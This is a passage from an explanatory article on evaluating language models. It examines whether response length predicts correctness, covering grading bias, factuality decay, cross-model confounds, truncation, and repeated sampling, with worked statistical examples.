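Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show how such errors distort tests of confidence signals, the measures researchers use to predict which answers are wrong. Suppose four correct replies to the Nobel question have 2, 4, 10 and 12 words, and two wrong replies have 3 and 11. The correct reply is shorter in four of the eight pairs, so shortness has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. If the F1 rule grades the replies, it fails the correct ones of 10 and 12 words, leaving two marked right and four marked wrong. The reply marked right is now shorter in seven of the eight pairs, and the AUROC rises to 0.875. Shortness appears to predict correctness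 because the F1 rule marked long correct replies as wrong.

The same distortion affects signals whose dependence on length is less obvious. One popular signal is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each token it wrote. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.59 for five tokens and 0.12 for twenty, so longer replies look less certain even when the model was equally sure of every token. This signal looks better than it is when the grader fails long replies, and worse when the grader favours them, as experts may under a halo effect. Grading errors unrelated to the signal are less harmful, because they pull its AUROC towards 0.5 without giving any method an advantage.

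Santilli and colleagues found this pattern when they tested seven automatic graders on replies from four models to four sets of questions. Simple counts of tokens or characters competed well with more sophisticated signals when graders measured similarity to a reference answer, but came last when graders used another language model to judge whether a reply agreed with the reference. The model judges also agreed best with people who had marked 450 of the replies by hand, which suggests that much of the apparent value of shortness came from the grading.

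This is good evidence for using a model as the grader when a short reference answer exists. It does not show that a model would ignore length when rating an open-ended reply with no reference, where it would be in much the same position as the hip surgeons. Santilli and colleagues tested only question answering, and they advise checking any model judge against human marks before using it on a new task. They also warn against using the same model to grade answers and supply the confidence signal, because the grades and the signal could then share errors.

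### A right answer in a wrong explanation

A final answer can be right even when the explanation contains errors. A chatbot might give a shopkeeper the correct amount of tax but misstate the filing deadline in the next sentence. Exact-match grading would miss the mistake, while a careful expert might take off a point for it.

A longer explanation has more room for such mistakes. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 82% for ten claims and 45% for forty. The final answer may be just as reliable in both cases.

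This simple model assumes that claims stay equally reliable as a text grows and that one error does not make another more likely. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked it for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, at lengths from 100 to 500 words. A program then split each text into single facts and looked for support for each one on Wikipedia, then in Google search results if it found none there.

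Claims became less reliable as answers got longer. In the biographies, the share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. If the number of claims is proportional to the number of words, a 500-word biography contains nearly nine times as many unsupported claims as a 100-word one, compared with five times as many if the error rate were constant.

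Errors were nearly independent within a text. An unsupported fact made the next one slightly more likely to be unsupported (a correlation of about 0.1) but had no significant effect on later facts. Zhao and colleagues also put a false detail, such as a wrong date of birth, into the opening sentence of each biography and let the model continue. In the later sentences, 91.2% of facts were supported, compared with 90.8% after the original opening. They conclude that the decline comes mainly from the model running out of its most reliable facts and moving on to less certain details. Consistent with this, reliability fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several.

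Errors can be independent within each answer and still be more common in some answers than in others. Suppose every claim is right on half of all questions, and each claim is right 96% of the time on the other half. The average is still 98%, but the chance that a forty-claim answer has no errors is now 60%, not 45%. The simple model therefore underestimates the chance of an error-free answer when errors cluster in hard questions, but overestimates it when a long answer goes beyond what the language model can reliably get right.

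The checking program may account for part of the measured decline. It matched the majority view of human annotators on 89% of 786 facts, and it counted a fact as an error if it could find no support. Longer biographies probably contain more obscure details, which are harder to find online even when they are true.

How much one error matters also depends on the subject. In the cases of recovery from hepatic encephalopathy, Liu and colleagues found that all 12 of Qwen's replies met five of the seven checklist items, including meal timing and sources of protein. But 11 of the 12 also recommended too little protein or told the patient to cut back on it, which can worsen muscle loss. A total score makes such a reply look mostly right. Researchers can avoid this by separately recording false claims, missing claims, and whether the final answer is correct.

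## Comparing models that write more with models that write less

Once the answers have been graded reliably, the quickest comparison is between models. Many benchmark reports list each model's accuracy beside the number of tokens it used, so a reader can plot accuracy against average length, with one point per model, and calculate a correlation in minutes. But each point averages hundreds or thousands of answers, which removes the variation in length within a model, so the correlation is little help in deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

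The models being compared must answer the same questions under the same instructions and token limit. A plot of accuracy against length is useful before any calculation, because accuracy can rise with length and then fall. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found this pattern in many groups of models trained from a common starting point to write at different lengths. On one set of competition maths problems, a version averaging about 6,600 tokens scored 24.7%, while a version trained without length control used over 12,000 tokens and scored 19.5%. A correlation coefficient can miss such a peak. If three models average 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens and score 50%, 60% and 50%, the correlation is zero.

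When a comparison includes few models, only a strong correlation can be distinguished from chance. *RSI Arena* (2026), which compares ten models, puts the threshold at about 0.65 in either direction. With six models, it is about 0.81.

### Olympiad problems

*DOoM* (Kuleshov, Kompanets and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case for longer responses. The researchers gave 26 models maths and physics problems in Russian, ranging from school exercises to olympiads. They marked final answers against a key and counted all the tokens each model generated during the test, including reasoning traces. Token count and overall score had a Pearson correlation of 0.71 (0.79 for maths and 0.60 for physics). The researchers take this as a sign that extensive reasoning is critical to success.

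However, the 26 models include two very different kinds. Going by their names and token counts, 12 were running as reasoning models and 14 were not. Recalculating from the published scores gives:

| Models | Mean tokens for the whole test | Mean score | Correlation of tokens with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 reasoning models | 1.53 million | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 14 other models | 0.36 million | 0.33 | 0.41 |
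| All 26 | 0.90 million | 0.46 | 0.71 |

The reasoning models wrote about four times as much as the other models and scored much higher. This difference accounts for about 85% of the covariance, which measures how length and score vary together. Much of the 0.71 correlation therefore reflects the reasoning models' advantage, which could come from their longer working, the training that produced it, or their being newer and stronger in general.

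Part of the trend remains within the second group. The correlation there is 0.41, but it rises to 0.83 among the other 13 models when Gemma 3 4B is excluded. Gemma, a small Google model, used more tokens than any other model in the group (726,000) but scored only 0.18. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, a reasoning model, used slightly fewer (672,000) and scored 0.675, so writing more does not guarantee a high score.

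### Games in LearnArena

*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) reports that win rates tended to be lower when models generated more tokens. Its benchmark, LearnArena, has each model play eight games, including checkers and a spelling contest, against a fixed opponent. Across 88 pairs of a model and a game, the correlation between the average number of tokens a model generated per match and its win rate over 20 matches was about −0.28, which the paper describes as weak.

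A win rate differs from the share of questions answered correctly, and the number of tokens in a match depends partly on how many turns it lasts. The 88 points also combine differences between models with differences between games. Most models wrote a few hundred tokens per match in the spelling game and several thousand in Tak, a board game, so much of the variation in length comes from the games rather than the models.

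The −0.28 figure is also doubtful. The paper gives token counts for 11 models but win rates for only ten, and the 80 pairs with both numbers have a correlation of +0.04. No possible win rates for the missing model would lower the overall correlation to −0.28. Averaging over the games leaves one point per model and a correlation of +0.18, far below the threshold of 0.65. GPT-4o had the highest average win rate (0.75) with about 1,500 tokens per match, while Qwen3-8B wrote twice as much and had a win rate of 0.49. The published data therefore give no good reason to believe that length and success are related in either direction.

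### Six versions of one medical model

Comparing versions of a single model removes many of the differences between unrelated models. In *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning*, Agha and Anwar (2026) made five new versions of Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model from Alibaba, by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). The original model and all five new versions answered the same 2,450 medical exam questions, and the researchers measured the length of every response with the same tokenizer.

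| Checkpoint | Median tokens | Accuracy | Responses that reached the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 3,103 | 43.8% | 5.4% |
| A | 702 | 26.9% | 1.4% |
| B | 3,698 | 41.7% | 10.0% |
| C | 3,754 | 41.3% | 11.3% |
| D | 4,058 | 42.2% | 18.0% |
| E | 2,439 | 41.7% | 3.4% |

The Pearson correlation between response length and accuracy is 0.87 across all six checkpoints but −0.17 without checkpoint A. Checkpoints B and E had identical accuracy, although B's median response was about 1,260 tokens longer, and the parent was more accurate than three versions that wrote more. Agha and Anwar attribute the apparent trend to A alone and decline to run a formal test on six checkpoints they developed one after another.

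Brevity is also a poor explanation for A's low score. A was trained with extra weight on short reasoning traces from a different mixture of sources, and it had other problems afterward. Only 12% of its responses included the expected answer marker, compared with 97% for the parent, and it chose the first option unusually often. Checkpoint E also learned from short traces, but at normal weight, and it lost only two points. A also matched B on a second medical exam, where both scored 84.4%.

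Recalculating the correlation with each model left out in turn would show whether it depends heavily on a single model. Spearman's coefficient across the six models is only 0.38, which also suggests that it might.

### Why the direction can reverse

Even a strong, well-supported trend between models can point the wrong way for an individual answer. Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions. Model A averages 100 words and gets 60% right, while model B averages 300 words and gets 90% right. Now divide each model's answers into a shorter and a longer half:

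| | Average words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, shorter half | 60 | 70% |
| Model A, longer half | 140 | 50% |
| Model B, shorter half | 200 | 95% |
| Model B, longer half | 400 | 85% |

If every answer from model B is longer than every answer from model A, the shorter half of the 400 pooled answers comes entirely from A and is 60% accurate. The longer half comes from B and is 90% accurate. Longer answers then look more accurate by 30 percentage points, even though shorter answers are more accurate within each model, by 20 points for A and 10 for B.

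This is Simpson's paradox again, with models in place of the easy and hard questions in the earlier example. Sorting the pooled answers by length sorts them by model, and B is the better model at any length it uses. Someone who already has a 400-word answer from B should compare it with B's other answers, where it falls in the less reliable half, and disregard the fact that A's much shorter answers are usually worse.

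Researchers can avoid mistaking a pattern across models for a pattern across responses by plotting both. *MolecularIQ* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, plots accuracy against average response length across models and, in a separate graph, compares the lengths of failed and successful responses from the ten best-performing models.

### What else differs between models

Models differ most obviously in capability. A model with more knowledge may need less working to reach a correct answer, and GPT-4 was both briefer and more accurate than GPT-3.5 on the ophthalmology questions. Capability varies among newer models too. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran everyday tasks, such as identifying birds and decoding ciphers, daily in late August 2026. Cohere's Command A+ averaged over 10,000 output tokens, the most of any model, and scored 47%. The most accurate model,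 GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73% while writing about as much as Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored below 50%. The prompts asked for only the answer, so most of Command A+'s tokens were presumably hidden working.

Training models to reason lengthens their responses and usually raises their accuracy on maths, as the olympiad results suggest. A model's usual writing style can also affect length without improving accuracy. *RECOM* (2026) instructed five models to answer questions from Reddit in under 50 words, and their average answer lengths ranged from 11.9 to 32.8 words.

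In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) divided the tokens that each of 25 models generated by a measure of the work each puzzle required. The results ranged from 14 to 127 tokens per unit of work. Using a similar measure on four benchmarks, they found that models that were wordy on one were generally wordy on the others. Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in length. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 76% with an average of 6,232 tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75% with 14,416.

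Part of that last comparison comes from the token budget. Kaiser and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens for the question and response together, and Gemini often ran out. They separate the two sources of failure with a simple product:

accuracy = share of responses finished × accuracy among finished responses

If unfinished responses count as wrong, a model that finishes 80% of its responses within the length limit and gets 95% of those right has an accuracy of 76%, the same as a model that finishes every response and gets 76% right. Raising the limit would probably improve the first model's accuracy and make its average response longer, but would not affect the second model. Comparisons of models should therefore report the share of truncated responses alongside the average length.

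Token counts also depend on each model's tokenizer. Agha and Anwar removed this effect by recounting all the text with one tokenizer, but this is impossible for a hidden trace when the provider releases only its token count.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve these problems. Models from one developer often share training data, a tokenizer and a style, so they are not independent evidence. The 26 models in the olympiad study came from six developers, and ten were from OpenAI. All four models in the Russian GigaChat family wrote little and scored low, possibly for the same reason, but they count as four separate points in support of the trend. Averaging within each developer leaves six points and a correlation of 0.62, below the 0.81 needed for statistical significance with six independent observations. This correction is crude because it also discards real differences between a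 developer's models, but it shows how much of the apparent certainty depends on treating related models as independent.

### Separating length from the model with a regression

A researcher who has the individual answers, not just the averages, can estimate the effect of length and one model's advantage over the other together. In the invented example, a single straight line fitted to the four groups rises by 6.6 percentage points per 100 words. If each model has its own line, with the same slope but a separate height, the lines instead fall by 7.8 points per 100 words, and B's is about 46 points above A's.

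Leavitt, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, applied a more flexible version to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They work at DatologyAI, which developed the data-selection method they tested. They compared three pairs of models, with each pair a different size. Both models in a pair had the same starting language model and training procedure, but one learned from DatologyAI's selected data and the other from the standard collection. The selected-data models averaged 32 to 42 tokens per answer, against 56 to 60 for the others, and were about 17 percentage points more accurate. The regression tests whether the difference in length could explain the difference in accuracy, for instance because short answers are easier to mark as correct.

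To repeat it, make a table with one row per answer. Record whether the answer was right (1 or 0), its length *L*, which model wrote it, the benchmark, the size of the model, and an identifier for the question. Let *M* be 1 for the selected-data model and 0 for the other, and let *p* be the probability of a correct answer. Then fit a logistic regression, which any standard statistics package can do:

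log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *b* + *c* × *M* + *f*(*L*) + benchmark term + size term

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. The benchmark and size terms account for differences in difficulty between tests and in accuracy between model sizes. The function *f* is a spline, a smooth curve made by joining short polynomial pieces, so the effect of length can rise, level off or fall. Leavitt and colleagues gave it four degrees of freedom, which limits how much it can bend. Both models share this curve, and *c* is the offset between them.

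The average marginal effect converts the offset from log-odds to percentage points. For each row, the fitted equation gives the probability of a correct answer with *M* set to 1 and with *M* set to 0, keeping everything else unchanged. The effect is the average difference between these two probabilities across all rows. With an offset of 1, for example, a 50% chance becomes 73% and a 90% chance becomes 96%, so the average effect over those two rows is about 15 points. Several models answer each question, so the standard errors should be clustered by question to avoid treating related rows as independent.

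Across about a million answers to nearly 50,000 questions, the selected-data models were 17.6 points more accurate at the same length (95% confidence interval 13.3 to 21.8). The gap was 17.1 points without adjusting for length, and 17.9 points with length measured in characters instead of tokens. Leavitt and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to the models and not to the length of their answers. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, because only the training data differed within each pair.

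This result is weaker evidence about length in general. Most of the answers were very short, in a range where the fitted curve is nearly flat, so there was little effect of length to remove. The analysis also assumes that one curve fits every model. If extra words help one model and harm another, a single curve will hide both effects. Fitting a separate curve for each model and checking whether it predicts better would test this assumption. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has the same problem because it estimated the effect of length in two models and applied it to ten. It presents the adjusted scores only as a sensitivity analysis.

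Question difficulty is also a possible confound, because the benchmark terms account for differences in difficulty between tests but not between questions within a test. Both models in a pair answered the same questions, so a repeat of the study could add a term for each question.

Finally, a comparison at matched length requires the models' response lengths to overlap. Leavitt and colleagues compared their models with an outside model only if at least 10% of one model's responses fell within the middle 80% of the other's range of lengths. Among the seven outside models that qualified, the results at matched length ranged from a 7-point lead for Qwen3.5-2B over the selected-data model to a 10-point lead for the selected-data model over InternVL3-2B. The larger Qwen3.5-4B did not qualify because only 2.2% of its responses fell within the required range. Its median response was 626 tokens,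 against 3 for the selected-data model of similar size. The two had nearly the same accuracy, 70% and 69%, but Qwen3.5-4B almost never gave three-token answers, so these data cannot show how accurate it would be at that length.

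## Comparing the questions one model gets right with those it gets wrong

Comparing one model's answers across questions removes the differences in training, tokenizer and style that complicate comparisons between models. In most published comparisons of this kind, a model's wrong answers are longer than its right ones, sometimes three times as long. There are two simpler explanations to check before concluding that long answers go wrong more often. Hard questions may produce both more text and more errors, and a response that never reaches an answer is usually very long and marked wrong.

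### How much longer the wrong answers are

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) gives average token counts for four openly available models on three tests. MATH500 has competition problems, AIME 2024 has 30 harder ones, and MMLU-STEM has multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. Only the two R1-Distill models are reasoning models. Each cell gives the average for right answers, then the average for wrong ones.

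| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 / 11,519 | 7,462 / 14,269 | 1,577 / 3,431 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 / 10,436 | 6,953 / 14,576 | 818 / 1,377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 477 / 815 | 779 / 989 | 382 / 460 |
| Phi-4 | 529 / 1,107 | 932 / 1,333 | 383 / 406 |

The wrong answers are longer on average in all 12 cases, by a factor ranging from 1.06 for Phi-4 on MMLU-STEM to 3.3 for the smaller reasoning model on MATH500. These averages can't establish the strong correlation between brevity and accuracy that Fatemi and colleagues describe, because they don't show how much the lengths vary, which is needed to calculate Cohen's *d* or estimate an AUROC.

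Su and colleagues do report correlations between a question's average response length and the share of its answers that were right. They sampled ten answers to every question from two small reasoning models, R1-Distill (the first model in the table above) and DeepScaleR (a version of R1-Distill with further training). The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH, a large collection of competition problems. They call a question easy for a model if all ten answers are right, hard if all ten are wrong, and medium otherwise.

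| Model and test | Tokens when right | Tokens when wrong | Pearson | Spearman | Easy / medium / hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, GSM8K | 1,375 | 3,069 | −0.53 | −0.37 | 64% / 32% / 4% |
| DeepScaleR, MATH | 2,460 | 6,106 | −0.68 | −0.64 | 71% / 19% / 10% |
| R1-Distill, GSM8K | 667 | 842 | −0.16 | −0.22 | 28% / 66% / 5% |
| R1-Distill, MATH | 2,907 | 6,521 | −0.72 | −0.68 | 47% / 42% / 12% |

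All four correlations are negative, but R1-Distill's is weak on GSM8K and strong on MATH, so the strength of the correlation depends on the test as well as the model.

Wrong answers also tend to be longer outside mathematics. *BARREL* (2025) tested five reasoning models on multiple-choice factual questions and found that all five wrote more when they were wrong. QwQ-32B used 136.5% more tokens in its wrong answers. The ten best models in *MolecularIQ* all wrote more on average when they got a chemistry question wrong. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, reports the same tendency in reasoning models of different sizes and from different developers. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 produced more long, wrong responses as questions about other people's beliefs became more complex. On another test of the same ability, the difference in length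 between right and wrong answers was less pronounced.

### What difficulty can produce on its own

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions in 200 words each, with 95% accuracy, and 100 hard questions in 600 words each, with 40% accuracy.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, 200 words each | 95 | 5 |
| Hard questions, 600 words each | 40 | 60 |
| Average length over both | 319 words | 569 words |

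Within each class, right and wrong answers are exactly the same length, so length doesn't help tell them apart. Across both classes, however, wrong answers average 250 words longer, and shortness predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.81, entirely because it separates easy questions from hard ones.

Real models do write more on harder questions, even when they make no mistakes. Su and colleagues looked at the MATH questions that DeepScaleR answered correctly all ten times. DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens on the questions that R1-Distill also always got right, and 2,833 on those that R1-Distill got wrong at least once. Errors cannot explain this difference, because every DeepScaleR answer in both groups was right.

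A regression can estimate how much of the length gap comes from difficulty by separating differences between questions from differences within the same question. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, did this for H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles. The fitted slopes imply that the models' reasoning traces were about 3.4 times as long on a puzzle that every model failed as on one that every model solved. On the same puzzle, failed traces were about 26% longer than successful ones. Difficulty therefore accounts for most of the overall gap, but apparently not all of it. The data contain only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so the 26% comes from comparing different models.

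Controlling for difficulty can reverse the result. On Cortes, a test of reasoning about relations, reasoning traces were longer for wrong answers than for right ones in all six reasoning models. After Wang adjusted for the question, traces were about 36% longer for right answers. This reversal is not robust, because each model made only five to eight errors and the direction flipped again when Wang added data from human test-takers to the regression.

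Comparing one model's repeated answers to the same question controls more directly for differences between questions. When Su and colleagues ranked the ten answers to each question by length, average accuracy peaked at the shortest, second-shortest or fourth-shortest answer, depending on the model and test. Very long answers did worse.

### Unfinished and unreadable answers

A few truncated responses can create a large gap in average length between right and wrong answers, because each is as long as the settings allow and is usually marked wrong. Suppose a model gives 80 right answers averaging 3,000 tokens and 20 wrong ones. If 18 of the wrong answers also average 3,000 tokens but the other two reach a limit of 32,000, the average for wrong answers is 5,900, almost twice the average for right answers, even though only 2% of all responses were truncated. Comparing medians would reveal the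 problem, because two extreme values barely affect the median.

Truncation rates of this size are common. In *Medmarks*, GLM-4.5 Air reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens on 2% of its responses and MiroThinker 1.5 30B on 13%. An unusually large share of these two models' wrong answers were also very long. A lower limit shortens the longest responses but also stops some that would have reached the right answer. Su and colleagues allowed about 8,000 tokens, and R1-Distill's wrong answers on MATH averaged 6,521, so many must have come close to the limit. In the study by Fatemi and colleagues, the same model's wrong answers to similar problems averaged 11,519 tokens.

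Researchers can check whether truncation affects the length gap between right and wrong answers by calculating the gap with and without truncated responses. They can also raise the token limit and rerun the test. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) raised the limit from 2,048 to 3,072 tokens for Claude-5-Sonnet on 360 logic tasks. In the rerun, 36 wrong decisions became right and 16 right decisions became wrong. Some decisions would probably have changed in any rerun, so a fair check would also repeat the test at the original limit.

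Some responses reach the limit because the model gets stuck in a loop of similar text. Kaiser and colleagues looked for loops by counting repeated four-item sequences near the end of truncated responses. On CogniLoad, their main set of logic puzzles, about half of these sequences were repeats, compared with 7% on GSM8K. They also compressed the reasoning traces with file-compression software, since repetitive text shrinks more. In one trace, the model went through 48 rules in turn and noted each time that the rule had not changed the colour of a character's underwear. Loops are failures from a user's point of view, so researchers should report them separately instead of discarding them.

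A complete answer can also be marked wrong because the grading software can't read it. The counts published by Fatemi and colleagues suggest that this happened to Phi-4. It got 80% of its MATH500 answers right but only 24% on MMLU-STEM, where random guessing among four options would score 25%. Many of its "wrong" answers were probably right but in a format that the software didn't recognise. If so, the small gap of 23 tokens on that test is almost no evidence about how length relates to correctness.

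Sorting failures by type helps because counting them all as wrong answers would mix very long responses with very short ones. *A Multidimensional Evaluation of Statistical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) separates incorrect answers from responses that reach no conclusion and from missing responses. Missing responses made up 20.5% of the total for Gemini 2.0, and GPT-5 reached no definite conclusion on 19.2% of questions. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) also records refusals and technical errors separately from unreadable answers.

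Unreadable answers cannot explain most of the failures in *MolecularIQ*. The best models often gave 80–90% of their responses in the required form, such as a whole number for a counting question, but even the top model was only 47.5% accurate. If 80% of a model's responses are readable and 40% are right, at least two-thirds of its failures are readable but wrong.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, compared the lengths of right and wrong responses on six maths benchmarks, checking answers with a program that reads mathematical notation. In nearly all the models they tested, longer responses were more likely to be wrong. Responses near the limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong, but errors also increased with length well below the limit, so truncation does not fully explain the pattern. It was stronger in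 models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, than in models trained to imitate worked examples.

This still leaves difficulty as a possible explanation, because some of the six benchmarks are much harder than others. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 85% on MATH500 and 29% on AIME 2024, so combining the benchmarks mixes easy and hard questions, much as the invented example does.

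Kaiser and colleagues excluded truncated responses and still found that wrong answers on CogniLoad averaged 1.23 times the length of right ones across 25 models. Three models had essentially no gap, and only two wrote less when wrong. Excluding truncated responses removes the longest failures and probably many of the hardest questions, so this ratio may understate the gap users would see.

### The Korean exception

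Son, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *KAIO*, ran 17 models three times each on 44 difficult maths problems in Korean and found a different pattern. Most models showed no statistically significant difference in length between right and wrong answers, and two wrote significantly more when they were right. The AUROCs below are estimates from the published values of *d*, assuming that the lengths of right and wrong answers follow bell curves with equal spreads.

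| | Tokens when right | Tokens when wrong | Cohen's *d* (right minus wrong) | P value | Estimated AUROC of shortness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8,807 | 5,532 | 0.59 | 0.0012 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10,931 | 6,570 | 1.27 | 0.0001 | 0.18 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the shorter answer is more likely to be the wrong one. Testing 17 models makes a chance finding more likely, but both P values remain significant after the usual correction, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.003. They still overstate the evidence, because the test treats a model's 132 responses as independent although they come from only 44 problems. Qwen3-32B scored below 15%, so it gave fewer than 20 right answers, which could come from as few as about seven problems. A few problems with unusually long solutions could have produced much of its gap.

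The results for the other models leave open whether length and correctness are related. A model with 20% accuracy would have about 26 right answers and 106 wrong ones. Even if all of these were independent, the test would often miss a difference in length smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. The difference for GPT-4 on the ophthalmology exam was 0.36 standard deviations, so a study of this size could easily have missed it.

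GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B sometimes write more when they are wrong. On CogniLoad, GPT-5 averaged 6,370 tokens when right and 11,856 when wrong, and Qwen3-32B averaged 3,994 and 4,772. A GPT-5 response of 10,000 tokens would be closer in length to its average wrong answer on CogniLoad, but closer to its average right answer on the other test.

The choice of questions may explain much of this contrast. Kaiser and colleagues varied the difficulty of their puzzles, which contain between 20 and 250 statements. Son and colleagues began with 331 problems and kept the 44 that an earlier generation of models consistently failed to solve. This removed most of the easy questions, which in other studies account for many of the short, correct answers. A narrower range of difficulty should weaken the link between length and errors, but this alone would only shrink the gap, so something else must explain why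 it reversed.

### Stopping early on questions that are too hard

Models may write less when a question is too hard for them. Suppose the model in the earlier example also answers 100 questions that it can hardly ever solve, writing 300 words each time with 5% accuracy. Across all 300 questions, wrong answers are still longer, averaging 409 words against 318 for right ones. If a researcher drops the easy questions, the comparison reverses, with right answers averaging 567 words and wrong ones 416, even though length still has no effect within any class.

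Su and colleagues found some evidence of this behaviour, which they call underthinking. In three of their four combinations of model and test, responses were longest on average for questions the model occasionally got right, and shorter for those it never did. For example, DeepScaleR averaged 6,646 tokens on MATH questions that it solved at least once but R1-Distill never did, and 5,846 on those that neither model ever solved. Su and colleagues suggest that a model may fail to recognise how hard such questions are, or lack the knowledge to continue.

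Kaiser and colleagues looked for early stopping across their 25 models and found little sign of it. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (3,581 tokens when right, 2,798 when wrong) and Qwen3-1.7B (4,303 and 3,853) wrote less on average when they failed. However, an average can hide a mixture of abandoned attempts and very long ones, as it does in Wang's human data. On the same H-ARC puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, but the failures varied widely. The fastest quarter of failed attempts involved a median of 16 edits to the puzzle grid, and the slowest quarter 79.

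For this reason, a graph of all the response lengths is more informative than two averages. If GPT-5 often stopped early on the Korean problems, its wrong answers should include a cluster of short ones. Some of these might be replies that no definite answer is possible, like those it gave on the statistics questions. Counting such replies separately from wrong numerical answers would show whether they account for the reversal.

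## Comparing repeated answers to the same question

If a model answers the same question many times and its wrong answers are longer, the difficulty of the question can't be the reason. The answers still differ because a randomly chosen early token can lead the model to use a different method, make a mistake or start over.

The model's settings also have to stay the same across attempts. For nine of their ten reasoning models, Feng and colleagues spread 16 attempts per question over four temperatures (temperature controls how random the token choices are). If a higher temperature makes a model both wordier and less accurate, temperature is a confound that repeating the question cannot remove.

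### Calculating the gap

For each question, subtract the mean length of the right answers from the mean length of the wrong ones. Then average the results over the questions:

gap = (1/*Q*) × Σ (mean length when wrong − mean length when right)

Here *Q* is the number of questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. The others have no gap to calculate, so they drop out. Suppose a model answers five questions five times each:

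| Question | Right answers | Wrong answers | Wrong minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, averaging 100 words | none | dropped |
| B | 4, averaging 200 words | 1, of 280 words | +80 |
| C | 2, averaging 500 words | 3, averaging 520 words | +20 |
| D | 1, of 450 words | 4, averaging 440 words | −10 |
| E | none | 5, averaging 900 words | dropped |

The average gap is (80 + 20 − 10)/3, or 30 words. If we instead pool all 25 answers, right answers average 229 words and wrong ones 623. Almost all of that 394-word gap comes from differences between the questions.

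Question B accounts for most of the 30 words, although its gap depends on a single wrong answer. Feng and colleagues use a variant that is less sensitive to such cases. They subtract each question's average length and average correctness from the values for its individual answers, then correlate the differences across all the answers. This gives more weight to questions with an even split of right and wrong answers.

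After dropping questions, the result describes only those that remain. In the example, this removes the easiest and the hardest question, along with ten of the 25 answers. Making more attempts at each question keeps more questions in the comparison. If a model has a 95% chance of getting a question right, ten attempts will all be right 60% of the time, but 100 attempts will all be right less than 1% of the time.

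Choosing between attempts can help only on the remaining questions, where some attempts are right and others are wrong. But someone with a single answer doesn't know whether her question is one of these, so the average gap may not apply to her case.

### Shorter attempts by reasoning models

*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* applies this calculation to two maths tests, a science test and a programming test, with 100 attempts per question for reasoning models and 256 for other models. The reasoning models' right answers tended to be shorter than their wrong ones, and the gap in length was widest on AIME, the harder maths test. The other models showed no stable relation between length and correctness, and their gaps were small except for Llama-3.1-8B on AIME.

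The two groups may differ partly because the study measures gaps in absolute length, and reasoning models write far more. If wrong answers are 10% longer, the gap is about 1,000 tokens for a model that averages 10,000 and only 50 for one that averages 500. Even so, the shopkeeper has little reason, based on these results, to prefer the shorter of two replies from an ordinary chatbot. She would do better to ask several more times and take the most common answer. This method, called majority voting, performed well for both kinds of model.

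Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, found that correct answers were shorter on average than incorrect ones in every reasoning model and test they tried, and that the difference was larger in weaker models. They also ranked five attempts at each question by length, much as Su and colleagues did. The longest attempts were about twice as long as the shortest, but accuracy varied much less between ranks. So length can be little help in choosing an answer, even when correct answers are consistently shorter on average.

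### The shortest and longest of 20 traces

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, found much larger differences in accuracy when they compared the shortest, the longest and a random reasoning trace from 20 attempts at each question. They left out traces that reached the token limit, so truncation cannot explain the results. The table gives accuracy averaged over three maths competitions with 30 problems each.

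| Model | Shortest trace | Random trace | Longest trace | Shortest minus longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% | 34.5 points |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% | 22.2 points |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% | 14.4 points |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% | 24.4 points |

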